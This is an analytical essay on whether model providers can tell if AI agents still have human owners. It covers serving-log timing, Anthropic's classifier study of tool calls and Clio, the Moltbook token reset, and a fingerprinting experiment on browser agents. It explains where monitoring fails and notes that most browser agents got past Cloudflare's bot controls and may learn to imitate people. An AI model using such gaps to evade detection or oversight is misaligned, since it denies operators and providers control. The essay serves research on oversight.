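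An unanswered question could be even more useful to a provider looking for ownerless agents, much like an unanswered email to the owner. But the 25-minute figure covers only questions after which the session continued, so it doesn't show how often people ignore a question and come back to the agent another day. Long interruptions are normal, and one Deep Research session resumed after 7.9 days. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports that in a day of production traffic, sessions in three applications, one similar to OpenClaw, spent far more time idle than working.

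### Traffic without turns

Providers can see pauses, tool loops and answered questions only in sessions with more than one request, and much API traffic consists of single-request sessions. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) lists a two-hour production trace of business API traffic with 173,000 requests in 173,000 sessions, an average of one per session. A coding trace of the same length averages 1.6 requests per session. In ServeGen, another study of production traffic, only about 10% of one model's requests were multi-turn.

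Some of these requests really are unconnected. A company might use a model to sort invoices and send each one in a separate request, with no history and no tools. Each request would look the same whether an employee drops the invoices into a folder one at a time or a script collects them overnight. To tell the difference, the provider would have to compare requests across hours or days to see how often similar work returns and at what times.

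### Work that starts itself

The Ant Group study has the best published data on this. Zheng and colleagues analysed a two-week sample of 11.69 million requests from 1.42 million tasks and about 948,000 sessions. The work included coding, testing, data analysis, office work and automated operations. Each task is a piece of work with one goal. It counts as user-triggered if a user interaction started it and agent-triggered if an automated activation did, however long the agent then worked alone.

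Agent-triggered tasks made up 35.8% of the total. They tended to be smaller:

| | User-triggered tasks | Agent-triggered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median requests per task | 2 | 2 |
| Requests per task, 99th percentile | 39 | 16 |
| Median prompt length (tokens) | 52,000 | 27,400 |
| Median answer length (tokens) | 206 | 136 |
| Median duration | 21.1 seconds | 7.6 seconds |

On this platform, sessions in which people started every task produced 61% of all requests and 80% of the requests in the largest 5% of sessions. People gave agents the long jobs, while timers and events mostly started short checks. A provider looking for agents without people would therefore be wrong to start with the heaviest users here.

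A provider still couldn't tell from prompt size alone whether a user or an agent triggered a single request. The middle half of prompts ran from 23,300 to 38,000 tokens in agent-triggered tasks and from 32,200 to 76,500 in user-triggered tasks, so a prompt of 35,000 tokens would be ordinary in either group.

Repetition is a clearer sign of automation. Zheng and colleagues grouped repeated instances of the same automated work and measured the time between instances. Groups with a median gap of 30 minutes or less contained 88.3% of the recurring tasks. The freelance programmer's half-hourly agent would therefore be typical on this platform.

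The 88.3% figure is a share of tasks, so it overstates how many separate automations run that often. A job that runs every five minutes produces 4,032 tasks in two weeks, while a daily job produces 14. When Zheng and colleagues counted each group once, the median gap was 30 minutes, but when they weighted groups by their number of tasks, it fell to 5.5 minutes. Counting repeated requests to find abandoned agents would have the same bias, because it would detect an agent that checks an inbox every five minutes long before one that writes a monthly report.

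Repeated prompts can reveal a timer even when the provider can't rebuild any sessions. If an agent wakes every 30 minutes and sends prompts with the same opening blocks under the same key, the provider can group those requests by their block hashes and measure the intervals between groups. This keeps the short gaps between requests within each wake from obscuring the timer. Over two weeks, the agent would wake 672 times, which is plenty to establish a regular interval, whereas Bailian's two-hour traces would contain only four or five wakes.

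Regular repetition doesn't distinguish forgotten jobs from useful ones. Even if a provider knew exactly what started each task, that knowledge alone wouldn't separate any ownerless agents from other automatic ones.

### Nights and weekends

Time of day is another clue. On Ant's platform, user-triggered tasks followed the working day, while agent-triggered tasks were spread more evenly over the 24 hours. Across the whole platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. Half of the consecutive user-triggered tasks in a session began within 82 seconds of each other, but 1% were more than eight hours apart, about the length of a night.

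These patterns are better evidence about a large group of tasks than about any one task. For illustration, if people started 90% of their tasks in the busier half of the day and agent-triggered tasks arrived evenly, then given the shares on Ant's platform, people would still have started about 26% of the tasks in the quieter half. A single request at 3:00 is therefore weak evidence that an agent triggered the task.

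An account that sends the same number of requests at 3:00 as at 15:00, every day for weeks, is much more likely to be running on a timer. But round-the-clock traffic can also come from a company with staff in Singapore, London and San Francisco who share one API key. Each office follows its own working day, so the total never drops much.

The opposite error is more serious for a provider looking for missing owners, because ownerless agents can also be active mainly during office hours. If an operator has restricted an agent's heartbeats to certain hours, that restriction stays in place after the operator is gone. Even without such a restriction, the freelance programmer's agent would probably be busier on weekdays. It wakes every half hour, but it makes more tool calls when clients and mailing lists have sent more email. The daily rhythm in its requests would then come from the people writing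 those emails, who may not know that the agent exists. The dissolved company's support chatbot would similarly be busiest when its visitors are awake.

A provider should therefore separate when work starts from how much work follows. In the inbox example, the starts are evenly spaced and only the amount of work varies with the working day, which suggests a scheduled job that processes other people's activity. In the chatbot example, both depend on when visitors are active, so a provider looking at a log without content could easily conclude that the customer is active.

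A change in rhythm might be more informative than the rhythm itself. If an account had irregular evening activity until March and only half-hourly bursts afterwards, someone may have stopped working on the agent in March. Detecting such a change requires a long record, such as the one-year production trace described in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026). The trace contains 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models, and its anonymised user identifiers let researchers follow an account over time. A record like this could show when the evening activity ended, but not whether the person had left or had finished setting up the agent.

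### From an agent platform to a plain API

Much of the Ant Group evidence depends on Ant running both the platform the agents work on and the models they call, which lets it connect an automated activation to the requests that follow. A company that only answers API calls receives the requests without that connection, so a heartbeat that Ant records as an agent-triggered task could appear in the company's logs as a message from the "user".

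A plain API provider can try to recover the missing information from hashes and timing, but ordinary features of customers' systems get in the way:

- **Proxies.** A shared proxy hides the original internet address, so the provider can't use it to tell one machine from another.
- **Prompt rewriting.** If a harness inserts the current time near the start of each prompt, the hashes there change. An extra token also shifts the boundaries of all the later 512-token blocks, so two prompts with nearly the same text may share no hashes after that point.
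- **Subagents.** A person's instruction may be in the parent's session while most of the resulting requests are in sessions that the subagents opened.
- **Pooled accounts.** When a whole organisation shares an account, an employee who types all day can hide a hundred forgotten jobs.

Pooling, the last problem, is probably the worst for this question because it can attach a real sign of a human to an agent that the person has never heard of. The first three problems mostly break links and make the provider miss signs of a human.

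These obstacles help explain why Anthropic states in its study of agent autonomy that it has no reliable way to link requests to its API into sessions, while Wang and colleagues link requests on Bailian with a rule that takes two lines to describe. Wang and colleagues could do this partly because they had an easier case. Their traces come from clusters that serve a single coding-agent product, and coding harnesses mostly add to the end of a prompt. Anthropic's public API, by contrast, receives requests from any program a customer writes.

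The two companies also need different levels of reliability. Wang and colleagues rebuilt sessions to analyse traffic and compare ways of assigning requests to machines. Their scheduler doesn't use the rebuilt sessions. It picks a machine for each request based on the request's turn number and cache matches, and a wrong pick just means that a machine has to process some text again. Linking requests wrongly would distort a study of how long agents work alone, and in a search for missing owners it could lead the provider to suspend a working key.

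Providers already link requests in a limited way whenever they use a cache. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, Claude's cache supplied 95.8% of all prompt tokens, so Anthropic's servers constantly match incoming text to text they have recently processed. But a match doesn't show that two requests belong to the same session, because strangers who use the same harness can share a long system prompt. On Bailian, such shared prompts account for 18–20% of all cache reuse. Cached text also expires quickly. After an hour's pause, the cache would rarely link a session to its earlier requests, and the pauses that matter for ownerless agents last for months.

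Both positions are therefore consistent, because a provider can probably link many requests from well-behaved coding harnesses over a few hours but not do so reliably across its whole API. Nobody has published a comparison of rebuilt sessions with true session identifiers across a range of harnesses, so the number of requests a provider can link correctly is unknown. Microsoft's logs would allow this comparison for its own applications because they contain prompt lengths and identifiers, but a full test would also need prompt hashes.

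Customers could also tell the provider whether anyone is waiting for responses. Lian and colleagues argue that providers should offer separate service classes for people and agents, because keeping responses fast enough for human readers wastes capacity when no human is waiting. In their test with long prompts, typical speed requirements reduced throughput by 20.4% for agent-like traffic and by 1.9% for human-like traffic. If providers passed some of the savings on as a discount, many customers would have a reason to declare which work can wait. A declaration would be more reliable than a guess from timing, at least when the customer made it, but it would show only that nobody was waiting for each answer. The freelance programmer, for example, would have had good reason to choose the cheaper class in January while still reading the agent's notes every morning.

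With better session links and accurate trigger labels, a provider could see how each piece of work started, but not whether anyone would notice if it failed. An agent that compiles a sales report at 6:00 every day leaves the same log whether the report goes to a manager who would call the IT department if it didn't arrive or to a mailbox that nobody reads.

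## What a classifier reading the content can tell

The prompts behind the sales report might show whether anyone reads it. The system prompt could name the manager who receives it, or the conversation history could contain her question about last week's figures. A log of times and hashes contains neither, so a provider that wants this evidence has to read the content. There is far too much content for people to read, so a model has to do most of the reading.

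Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is probably the most direct attempt by a provider to use a classifier to learn how much people take part in what agents do. The study examined whether a human was involved in each of nearly a million agent actions, though it was not designed to find abandoned agents.

### Judging tool calls one at a time

Anthropic's public API serves agents built by thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link their requests to one another. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call in context, including the system prompt and the preceding conversation, and estimated whether a human was involved, how complex the task was, what safeguards the agent had and whether the action was reversible. If the context didn't provide enough information, Claude could choose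 an answer such as "not inferable".

Claude also scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic didn't define each level and relied on Claude's general judgement, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them.

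Suppose the sample includes a call that the freelance programmer's agent made in September. Claude would see the standing instructions, the timer's prompt, the checklist and the agent's attempt to open an email. Unless the harness had included the earlier conversation in the call, Claude would not see that the same prompt had arrived every half hour since January. Judging each call in isolation misses this repetition, which was the clearest sign of automation in the serving logs.

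### What the classifier found

Claude estimated that 73% of the tool calls have a human in the loop in some way. A classifier that finds a person's question in the history could reasonably count every call in the tool loop that follows as having a human in the loop, so the figure doesn't mean that someone was typing or approving at 73% of the calls.

Anthropic also found that 80% of the calls come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. This is weaker evidence that a human is still overseeing the agent. If the programmer barred the agent from deleting email in January, the restriction still holds in September, even if nobody has checked on the agent since.

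Human involvement was less common in more complex tasks. Claude found it in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If so, a provider that treated low human involvement as a sign of neglect would tend to suspect some of its most experienced customers.

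Anthropic grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged their scores. The table shows four of the clusters with the highest autonomy and, for contrast, one with a low score.

| What the agents were doing | Mean autonomy | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring system health and status during heartbeat checks | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders to participants | 7.6 | 1.7 |
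| Monitoring email and alerting operators to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patient records for users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The freelance programmer's agent would fit well in the email cluster or, if it usually woke to find nothing to do, perhaps in the heartbeat cluster. (Engineers also use "heartbeat" for routine checks that a server is running, so that cluster may contain more than agents with timers.) The scores describe how independently the agents act, so an agent that alerts its operator to urgent messages could score 7.5 whether or not the operator still reads the alerts.

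The 73% is a share of tool calls, which can differ greatly from the share of agents. Suppose 100 coding agents each make 520 tool calls a day with a developer present, and 400 inbox agents each make one call every half hour with nobody present. The coding agents make 52,000 of the 71,200 daily calls, so 73% of the calls have a human in the loop even though only 20% of the agents do. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many sequential tool calls, especially software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the calls. The sample also leaves out requests in which the model calls no tool, such as a company's requests to sort invoices one by one.

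### Why the errors run mostly one way

When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, those that ruled out human involvement were nearly always correct, but Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds on human involvement.

The likely reason is that prompts are full of text written by people who aren't steering the agent. Anthropic's example is a user's message that an agent is moderating or analysing. The same problem arises with every email the freelance programmer's agent opens. A person has just typed "Could you send the revised invoice by Friday?", but that person is a client who has never heard of the agent.

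A classifier can also mistake old instructions that a harness resends for new input. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, which measures response times in recorded agent sessions, avoids this by counting only the latest user message before the model's first output. A provider's classifier could apply a similar rule, but it could still confuse a timer's prompt with one a person typed.

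Tests may also cause errors. Some of the sampled calls appear to come from evaluations, and the classifications don't separate these from real use. If a second model plays the customer in a test, its lines may look as human as a real customer's.

A verdict of "no human" probably requires more specific evidence, such as a system prompt describing a scheduled run or a history containing only tool results. Such evidence seems less likely to appear in ordinary prompts while someone is steering the agent, which would explain why these verdicts are so reliable.

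How far the true share lies below 73% depends on how often the classifier's "human" verdicts are wrong. If every "no human" verdict were right and 10% of the "human" verdicts were wrong, the true share would be about 66%. If 25% were wrong, it would be about 55%. Sampling error adds almost nothing to this uncertainty, because a random sample of nearly a million independent calls has a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points. A larger sample would not correct the classifier's mistakes.

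False "human" verdicts could also be more common among simple tasks, because some of them, such as moderating a comment, necessarily include human text in the prompt. The gap between 87% and 67% would then partly reflect misclassification.

Anthropic could not inspect the customers' data by hand, for privacy reasons, and validated the classifications against internal data where possible. But a company that builds models presumably uses agents differently from most of its customers. An error rate measured on Anthropic's own coding work might therefore understate the errors on support chatbots, where nearly every prompt contains human text, which hardly ever comes from the operator.

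### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic could see entire sessions in Claude Code. The study measures turns, which last from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn is about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a different set of Claude Code data, likewise found that only the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour.

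An agent that has had no human input for six months is extremely unusual by that standard, but the standard comes from interactive sessions, in which a person normally returns. Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people and is also limited to interactive use. It describes the non-interactive use it leaves out as "a substantial share of activity" and calls finding a way to measure it a priority. Abandoned agents would mostly be in that unmeasured activity.

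The interactive data do show how supervision changes with experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | about 9% |

Users who approve every action can reject a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let Claude proceed have to step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the combination of more automatic approval and more interruptions as a shift from approving each action to some form of active monitoring. The evidence is indirect. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people adjusting their settings, since Claude Code asks for approval by default.

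*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent has the most autonomy when the user is an observer, so even a fully autonomous agent can have a person watching it.

Most of that attention would not show up in a transcript. A typical session in the follow-up study has about four turns. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and the interruptions are independent, about 69% of four-turn sessions contain none. A classifier that looked for interruptions would find none in those sessions, even if the user had watched every step.

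Long stretches of automatic work can be a sign of a capable user. Anthropic had Claude rate users' expertise in their task from what they wrote. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. Overall, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An expert's transcript can therefore be almost all machine activity and still follow the expert's plan.

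Counting every approval as oversight would be the opposite mistake. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest if approvals are only a formality. It proposes measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch deliberately incorrect test proposals, which are blocked before they can do harm. A provider could calculate some of these measures for its own coding tool. In API traffic, though, a reply of "approved" might come from a careful reviewer, an inattentive one or a script.

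### Oversight outside the transcript

Even a correct "no human" verdict covers only what Claude could see in the context of the call. Anthropic notes that an agent that seems autonomous at the API may have human review downstream that the provider cannot observe. For example, a coding agent might run unattended overnight and submit its changes to someone who reads every line in the morning.

For the same reason, 73% is an upper bound only on human involvement that is visible in the context. The share of agents' work that someone checks at some point could be higher.

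Many businesses choose to run agents with no person present. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found six, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, that can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then complete the task without human involvement. The companies that set up these agents may still have administrators who receive alerts and can switch the agents off. So even if a classifier correctly detects no human in such an agent's tool calls, the provider can't conclude from this that the agent has no owner.

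If ownerless agents are rare, they make few of the 27% of calls with no apparent human in the loop. The 27% may also include calls that Claude couldn't classify either way.

### From a population to one account

Anthropic's main tool for analysing conversations without having staff read them is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. Clio takes a large sample of conversations and turns it into summaries of groups:

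1. A model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its language or a short summary of what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses an algorithm called k-means to group summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
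4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore. It leaves out groups that are too small, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. The autonomy study also set minimums for both tool calls and customers, so work that only a few customers do with Claude doesn't appear in its clusters.

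An ownerless agent disappears from this output. If it does something unusual, Clio drops its group for being too small, and if it does something common, Clio averages it with agents that have owners. For example, if ten of 2,000 accounts running heartbeat checks were ownerless, the group would have practically the same title and mean autonomy without them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

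These limits are acceptable in a tool for studying populations. If Anthropic knew that 10% of its "human" verdicts were wrong, it could lower its estimate from 73% to 66% without knowing which ones. To act on an account, it would need to know whether that account's verdict was wrong. Clio's reported accuracy doesn't show this either. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad topic, but a classifier can correctly label a conversation as being about email without detecting whether anyone is reading the replies.

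Classifying more calls from the same account wouldn't help much if the wording of its prompt causes the error. If the programmer's checklist had said "Tell Anna when a client writes", Claude might conclude at every wake that Anna was following the work.

Clio can't point to one account because of how Anthropic sets it up for research. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues leave out the size thresholds and the privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. They also run this version on some API traffic, excluding certain customers, such as trusted organisations with zero data retention. This version has led to bans. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and an investigation showed they were working together.

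In that case, the similarity between accounts revealed them. Similarity is less helpful with ownerless agents, because thousands of well-supervised agents may use the same harness and default prompt. Anthropic's staff also examined the accounts themselves before banning them, and as of 2024 Anthropic took no automatic enforcement action based on Clio's clusters alone.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking accounts individually. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81. Agents' prompts are much longer, but at the price they assumed for the model that reads the conversations, reading one 50,000-token prompt from each of a million accounts would cost about $12,500. The provider's promises to customers may not allow it to read these prompts, however.

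If a provider read individual accounts, it could look for signs of neglect as well as signs of people. Agents often need something that only a person can supply. Anthropic reports that when Claude stopped by itself in Claude Code, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials or access. Suppose the password for the programmer's inbox expires in April. From then on, the login fails each time the agent wakes, and the harness sends the error to the model as a tool result, which the provider can see.

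An owner who was reading the agent's notes would probably fix a failing login. If 90% of owners who remain would do so within a month, a month of failed logins would lower the probability that the owner remains from 0.92 to about 0.53. The provider would have to follow the same account for that month, which a random sample of single tool calls doesn't allow. It would also miss any forgotten agent whose password still works.

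## Tests against known outcomes: the Moltbook shutdown and agent fingerprinting

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went offline on 31 January 2026 after the security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database, including the secret tokens that about 1.5 million agents used to log in. Moltbook reset every token before reopening. An agent could then post again only if a person restored its access, so the reset gave evidence of which agents still had someone behind them.

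If an agent came back after the reset, a person had almost certainly acted. The reset therefore provided a known outcome, which the serving logs and classifier studies lack. A February 2026 preprint used this outcome to check a simple test for human involvement based on when an agent posts. This check is the closest thing to a real trial of the inference, although it concerns posts on a website rather than requests to a model.

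### Regular and irregular agents

The test uses the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts. The idea is that a heartbeat produces even gaps, while a person who prompts the agent whenever they feel like it produces uneven ones. Here are two invented agents that both post every four hours on average:

| | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
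|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular agent | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Irregular agent | 0.2, 0.3, 9, 0.5, 10 | 4.0 | 4.50 | 1.13 |

The regular agent's gaps differ from the mean by 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0 hours. The squares of these differences average 0.1, the square root of that is 0.32, and dividing by the mean gap of 4 hours gives 0.08. The same steps give 1.13 for the irregular agent.

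The preprint's author collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days and classified the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times:

| Coefficient of variation | Author's reading | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares leave out the 82.4% of agents that posted fewer than five times. That group probably includes many agents that people tried once and forgot.

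Five posts are also too few to measure this statistic reliably, because they give only four gaps. An agent that posts at random times has a true coefficient of 1, but with four gaps its measured coefficient will fall below 0.5 by chance between 13% and 20% of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. That is about the same as the share of agents classified as autonomous. The chance falls as posts accumulate, so this can't explain every regular agent, but it could explain many of those with close to five posts.

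An agent's class also depends partly on the observation window. An earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days and required only three posts, put 26.5% of the agents below 0.5 and 36.9% above 1.0. The author explains that a longer window reveals irregularity that a short one misses, while newly registered agents push the share of regular ones back up. In a window that slides across the data, the autonomous share ranges from 9.2% to 47.9%.

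### Who came back

Of the classified agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% of agents overall. Of the agents originally classed as autonomous, 75.4% never reappeared in the data. The author concludes that people drove the first wave of activity after the restart and that the timing test had correctly identified the agents they were running.

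However, a heartbeat could not have restored a token, so people must have brought regular agents back too. There may be a few exceptions. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe registration as a single call that any program can make, followed by a human's confirmation through email and a post on X. An agent with access to both accounts might complete these steps by itself. About a quarter of the autonomous agents reappeared, so somebody was responsible for those agents and reachable, even though their posts had looked as if a timer triggered them.

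Irregular agents made up 87.7% of the early returners, which is 2.4 times their 36.9% share in the ten-day version but only 1.6 times their 54.8% share in the fourteen-day version.

More seriously, the shutdown itself makes agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, with 20 such gaps before the shutdown, a 44-hour silence, and 20 more four-hour gaps afterward. Its coefficient of variation is 1.24, so the test would classify this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. An identical agent that never resumed posting has no long gap, so its coefficient stays at 0.

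The stated method uses all of an agent's posts and drops only gaps shorter than a second. The 36.9% baseline matches the classes for the whole ten days, including the days after the restart, so the returning agents were probably classified with the long shutdown gap included. If so, the gap would make many regular agents look irregular, and the calculation would produce a surplus of irregular agents among the returners even if timing had nothing to do with people. If the 75.4% is also based on these classes, it is too high, because the gap would have moved many returning regular agents out of the autonomous class. Classifying every agent on its posts before the shutdown would remove the problem.

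This may also explain how the autonomous share could reach 47.9% soon after a restart in which 87.7% of early returners were irregular. The two figures can't describe the same agents measured in the same way, since at most 52.1% of agents can be irregular if 47.9% are autonomous. The 47.9% comes from a short window that includes newly registered agents. A window that starts after the restart also excludes the long gap, so a returning agent that posts on a regular schedule would look regular again.

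The preprint's dates are also inconsistent. It gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but its start and restart times, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are nearly 68 hours apart. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would fit the 44 hours, and other data favour that date. The preprint counts 101 comments on 2 February from the site's four busiest commenters, and Zerhoudi and colleagues show a spike in activity that day. If the site reopened on 2 February but the analysis used 3 February, its "first six hours" began a day late and missed the agents that returned first.

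The author collected, analysed and wrote up the data in under three weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. I think the shutdown was a very good experiment that still needs a careful analysis.

### Reasons for not coming back

Even if three-quarters of the autonomous agents did disappear, a missing owner is only one possible reason. The most obvious alternative is that their owners had lost interest in Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the site for 40 days and found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments had gone quiet at least two days before the end of that period. The largest group was last active around 1–2 February, close to the reset, but Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a wave of new agents that didn't last.

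The 75.4% would be more informative alongside the same figure for irregular agents. Timing would be a good indicator of whether an agent has an owner willing to repair a login if only 30% of irregular agents disappeared, but it would be no use for this if 75% of them also did.

Some apparent disappearances may not be real. An agent that its owner registered again under a new name would count as one lost agent and one new one. The data also end about a week after the restart, so an owner who fixed the login after a two-week holiday would count as never having returned.

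The agents aren't independent of one another. In the first ten days, 31% of them belonged to a group of at least three with the same base name, such as a word followed by different numbers. A single person may have run each group. If someone with 100 agents decided not to bother with the reset, that one decision would appear in the data as 100 disappearances.

The main difficulty for a model provider is that owners can leave Moltbook and keep using their agents. An owner could let the Moltbook login lapse and still read the agent's summary of their email every morning. The agent would disappear from the site, but the provider would still receive its requests.

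### Irregular timing without a person

The test also assumes that a machine's posts are regular. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same statistic to the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study and found that 99 were irregular, but they drew the opposite conclusion. These agents acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, and 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second. The busiest agent produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can post. The two analyses differ in part because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and very short gaps, while the preprint excluded both. But a result that reverses when an agent's comments are added isn't a dependable sign of a human.

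In one example from the preprint, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first ten days. Nearly all of their comments with usable timestamps fell on 5 February, and when two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Their activity was very irregular over the ten days, but the preprint concludes that one person ran all four with a script.

Several ordinary things make an unattended agent irregular:

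- **Events.** OpenClaw agents can reply at once when another agent mentions them, so their timing depends on when others write.
- **Retries.** If a post fails and the harness tries again a minute later, the record gains short gaps that no person caused.
- **Sleeping computers.** Suppose an agent runs every half hour on a laptop that is open from 9:00 to 17:00. Each day has 16 gaps of half an hour and one of 16 hours, which gives a coefficient of about 2.6.

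A person does cause the laptop's irregularity by opening the lid every morning, but may have forgotten that the agent is installed.

An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post. If it wakes every four hours and posts a random half of the time, the coefficient for its posts is 0.71, which puts it in the mixed class. The coefficient would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke.

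This matters because it isn't clear how often Moltbook's agents woke. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes visits about every four hours, and the preprint gives four hours as the minimum. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote instructions that give 30 minutes. Moltbook changed its instructions several times, so both figures may have been correct at different dates. If an agent woke every 30 minutes and posted on one wake in eight, it would still post every four hours on average, but the coefficient would be 0.94, almost the same as for random posting.

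*Fast Response or Silence* (2026) reports a direct test for the four-hour rhythm, which places each event at its position within a four-hour cycle and checks whether events cluster at any point. They do, but so slightly that the clustering is detectable only because there are so many events, and a search for repeating cycles found no dominant one at four hours. This is evidence against the agents acting in step, but much weaker evidence against individual agents keeping a four-hour schedule. If thousands of agents each wake every four hours but start at different times, their combined activity is flat.

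The preprint's other evidence gives the timing test little support. The author had a language model rate the posts for features such as promotion and unnatural wording, and sorted the owners' accounts on X by their followers and names. If timing, content and ownership all reflected human involvement, they should agree to some extent. The association between timing and each of the others was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). The author takes this to mean that the signals capture different sides of an agent's behaviour, and relies mainly on the shutdown as evidence. It could equally mean that one of the signals doesn't measure human involvement at all. Testing this would require agents whose operators had recorded when they intervened, and the author acknowledges having no such records.

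The preprint also traced the themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a crustacean religion, and found that none of them began with a clearly autonomous agent. In the ten-day version, four of the six agents that started these themes had enough posts to classify. That version counted 26.5% of agents as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones 29% of the time.

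By contrast, Lewis (2026) argues in *Autoreflection* that the machine signatures of three Moltbook agents rule out human puppeteering. Her data include 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, with timestamps finer than a second. Such evidence can show that nobody was typing the posts, but not that nobody had written the agent's personality file, which sits on the owner's computer or virtual machine, or that nobody was reading what the agent wrote.

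In the 2010s, researchers looked for Twitter bots partly with timing tests, which checked whether an account posted more regularly than a person could. Posting on a schedule was at least unusual for a person. On Moltbook every account is supposed to be a program, so timing tests must be used to detect the people behind the programs, which is harder.

### Agents and people in a controlled experiment

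In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website and arranged every visit to it, so they knew which visitors were agents and which were human. The Moltbook research lacks such labels. The website recorded what each visitor's browser reported about itself and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Seven browsing agents, which operate a web browser for a user, each made 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or write in a forum. The agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use. Fifty-six students made 546 visits to do the same tasks on their own computers.

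The researchers then trained a classifier to sort visits into eight classes, one for each agent and one for humans. They trained it on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. In a harder test, they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| What the classifier could use | Tasks it had seen | A task it had not seen |
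|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | not tested |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The agents behaved very differently from the students. ChatGPT Agent pasted text into forms, and the agents that typed usually left 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far less than any student did. The agents' pointers jumped straight to where they were about to click, while the students' moved there along a path. The 80–20 split of visits may also have put the same student's computer in both the training and the test data, which would make the test in the first column somewhat easier.

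The lower scores on unseen tasks cover all eight classes, so the classifier may mostly have confused one agent with another rather than mistaken agents for people. But it was trained on only these seven agents and one group of undergraduates, and agents can change. Claude for Chrome normally filled in forms without any keystrokes, but it typed when prompted to. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents learn to imitate people more closely.

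They also tried the free bot controls of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites. These fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks.

Little of this helps a model provider. The website can record keystrokes and mouse movements, but the provider receives only what the harness sends, such as the text of a page or a screenshot. The provider also already knows that a program is calling its model. And the experiment tested whether agents could be detected, not whether they had owners. The researchers started all 7,000 agent visits and could have stopped any of them, so even a perfect classifier would have been wrong every time if someone had used it to infer that the agents had no owner.

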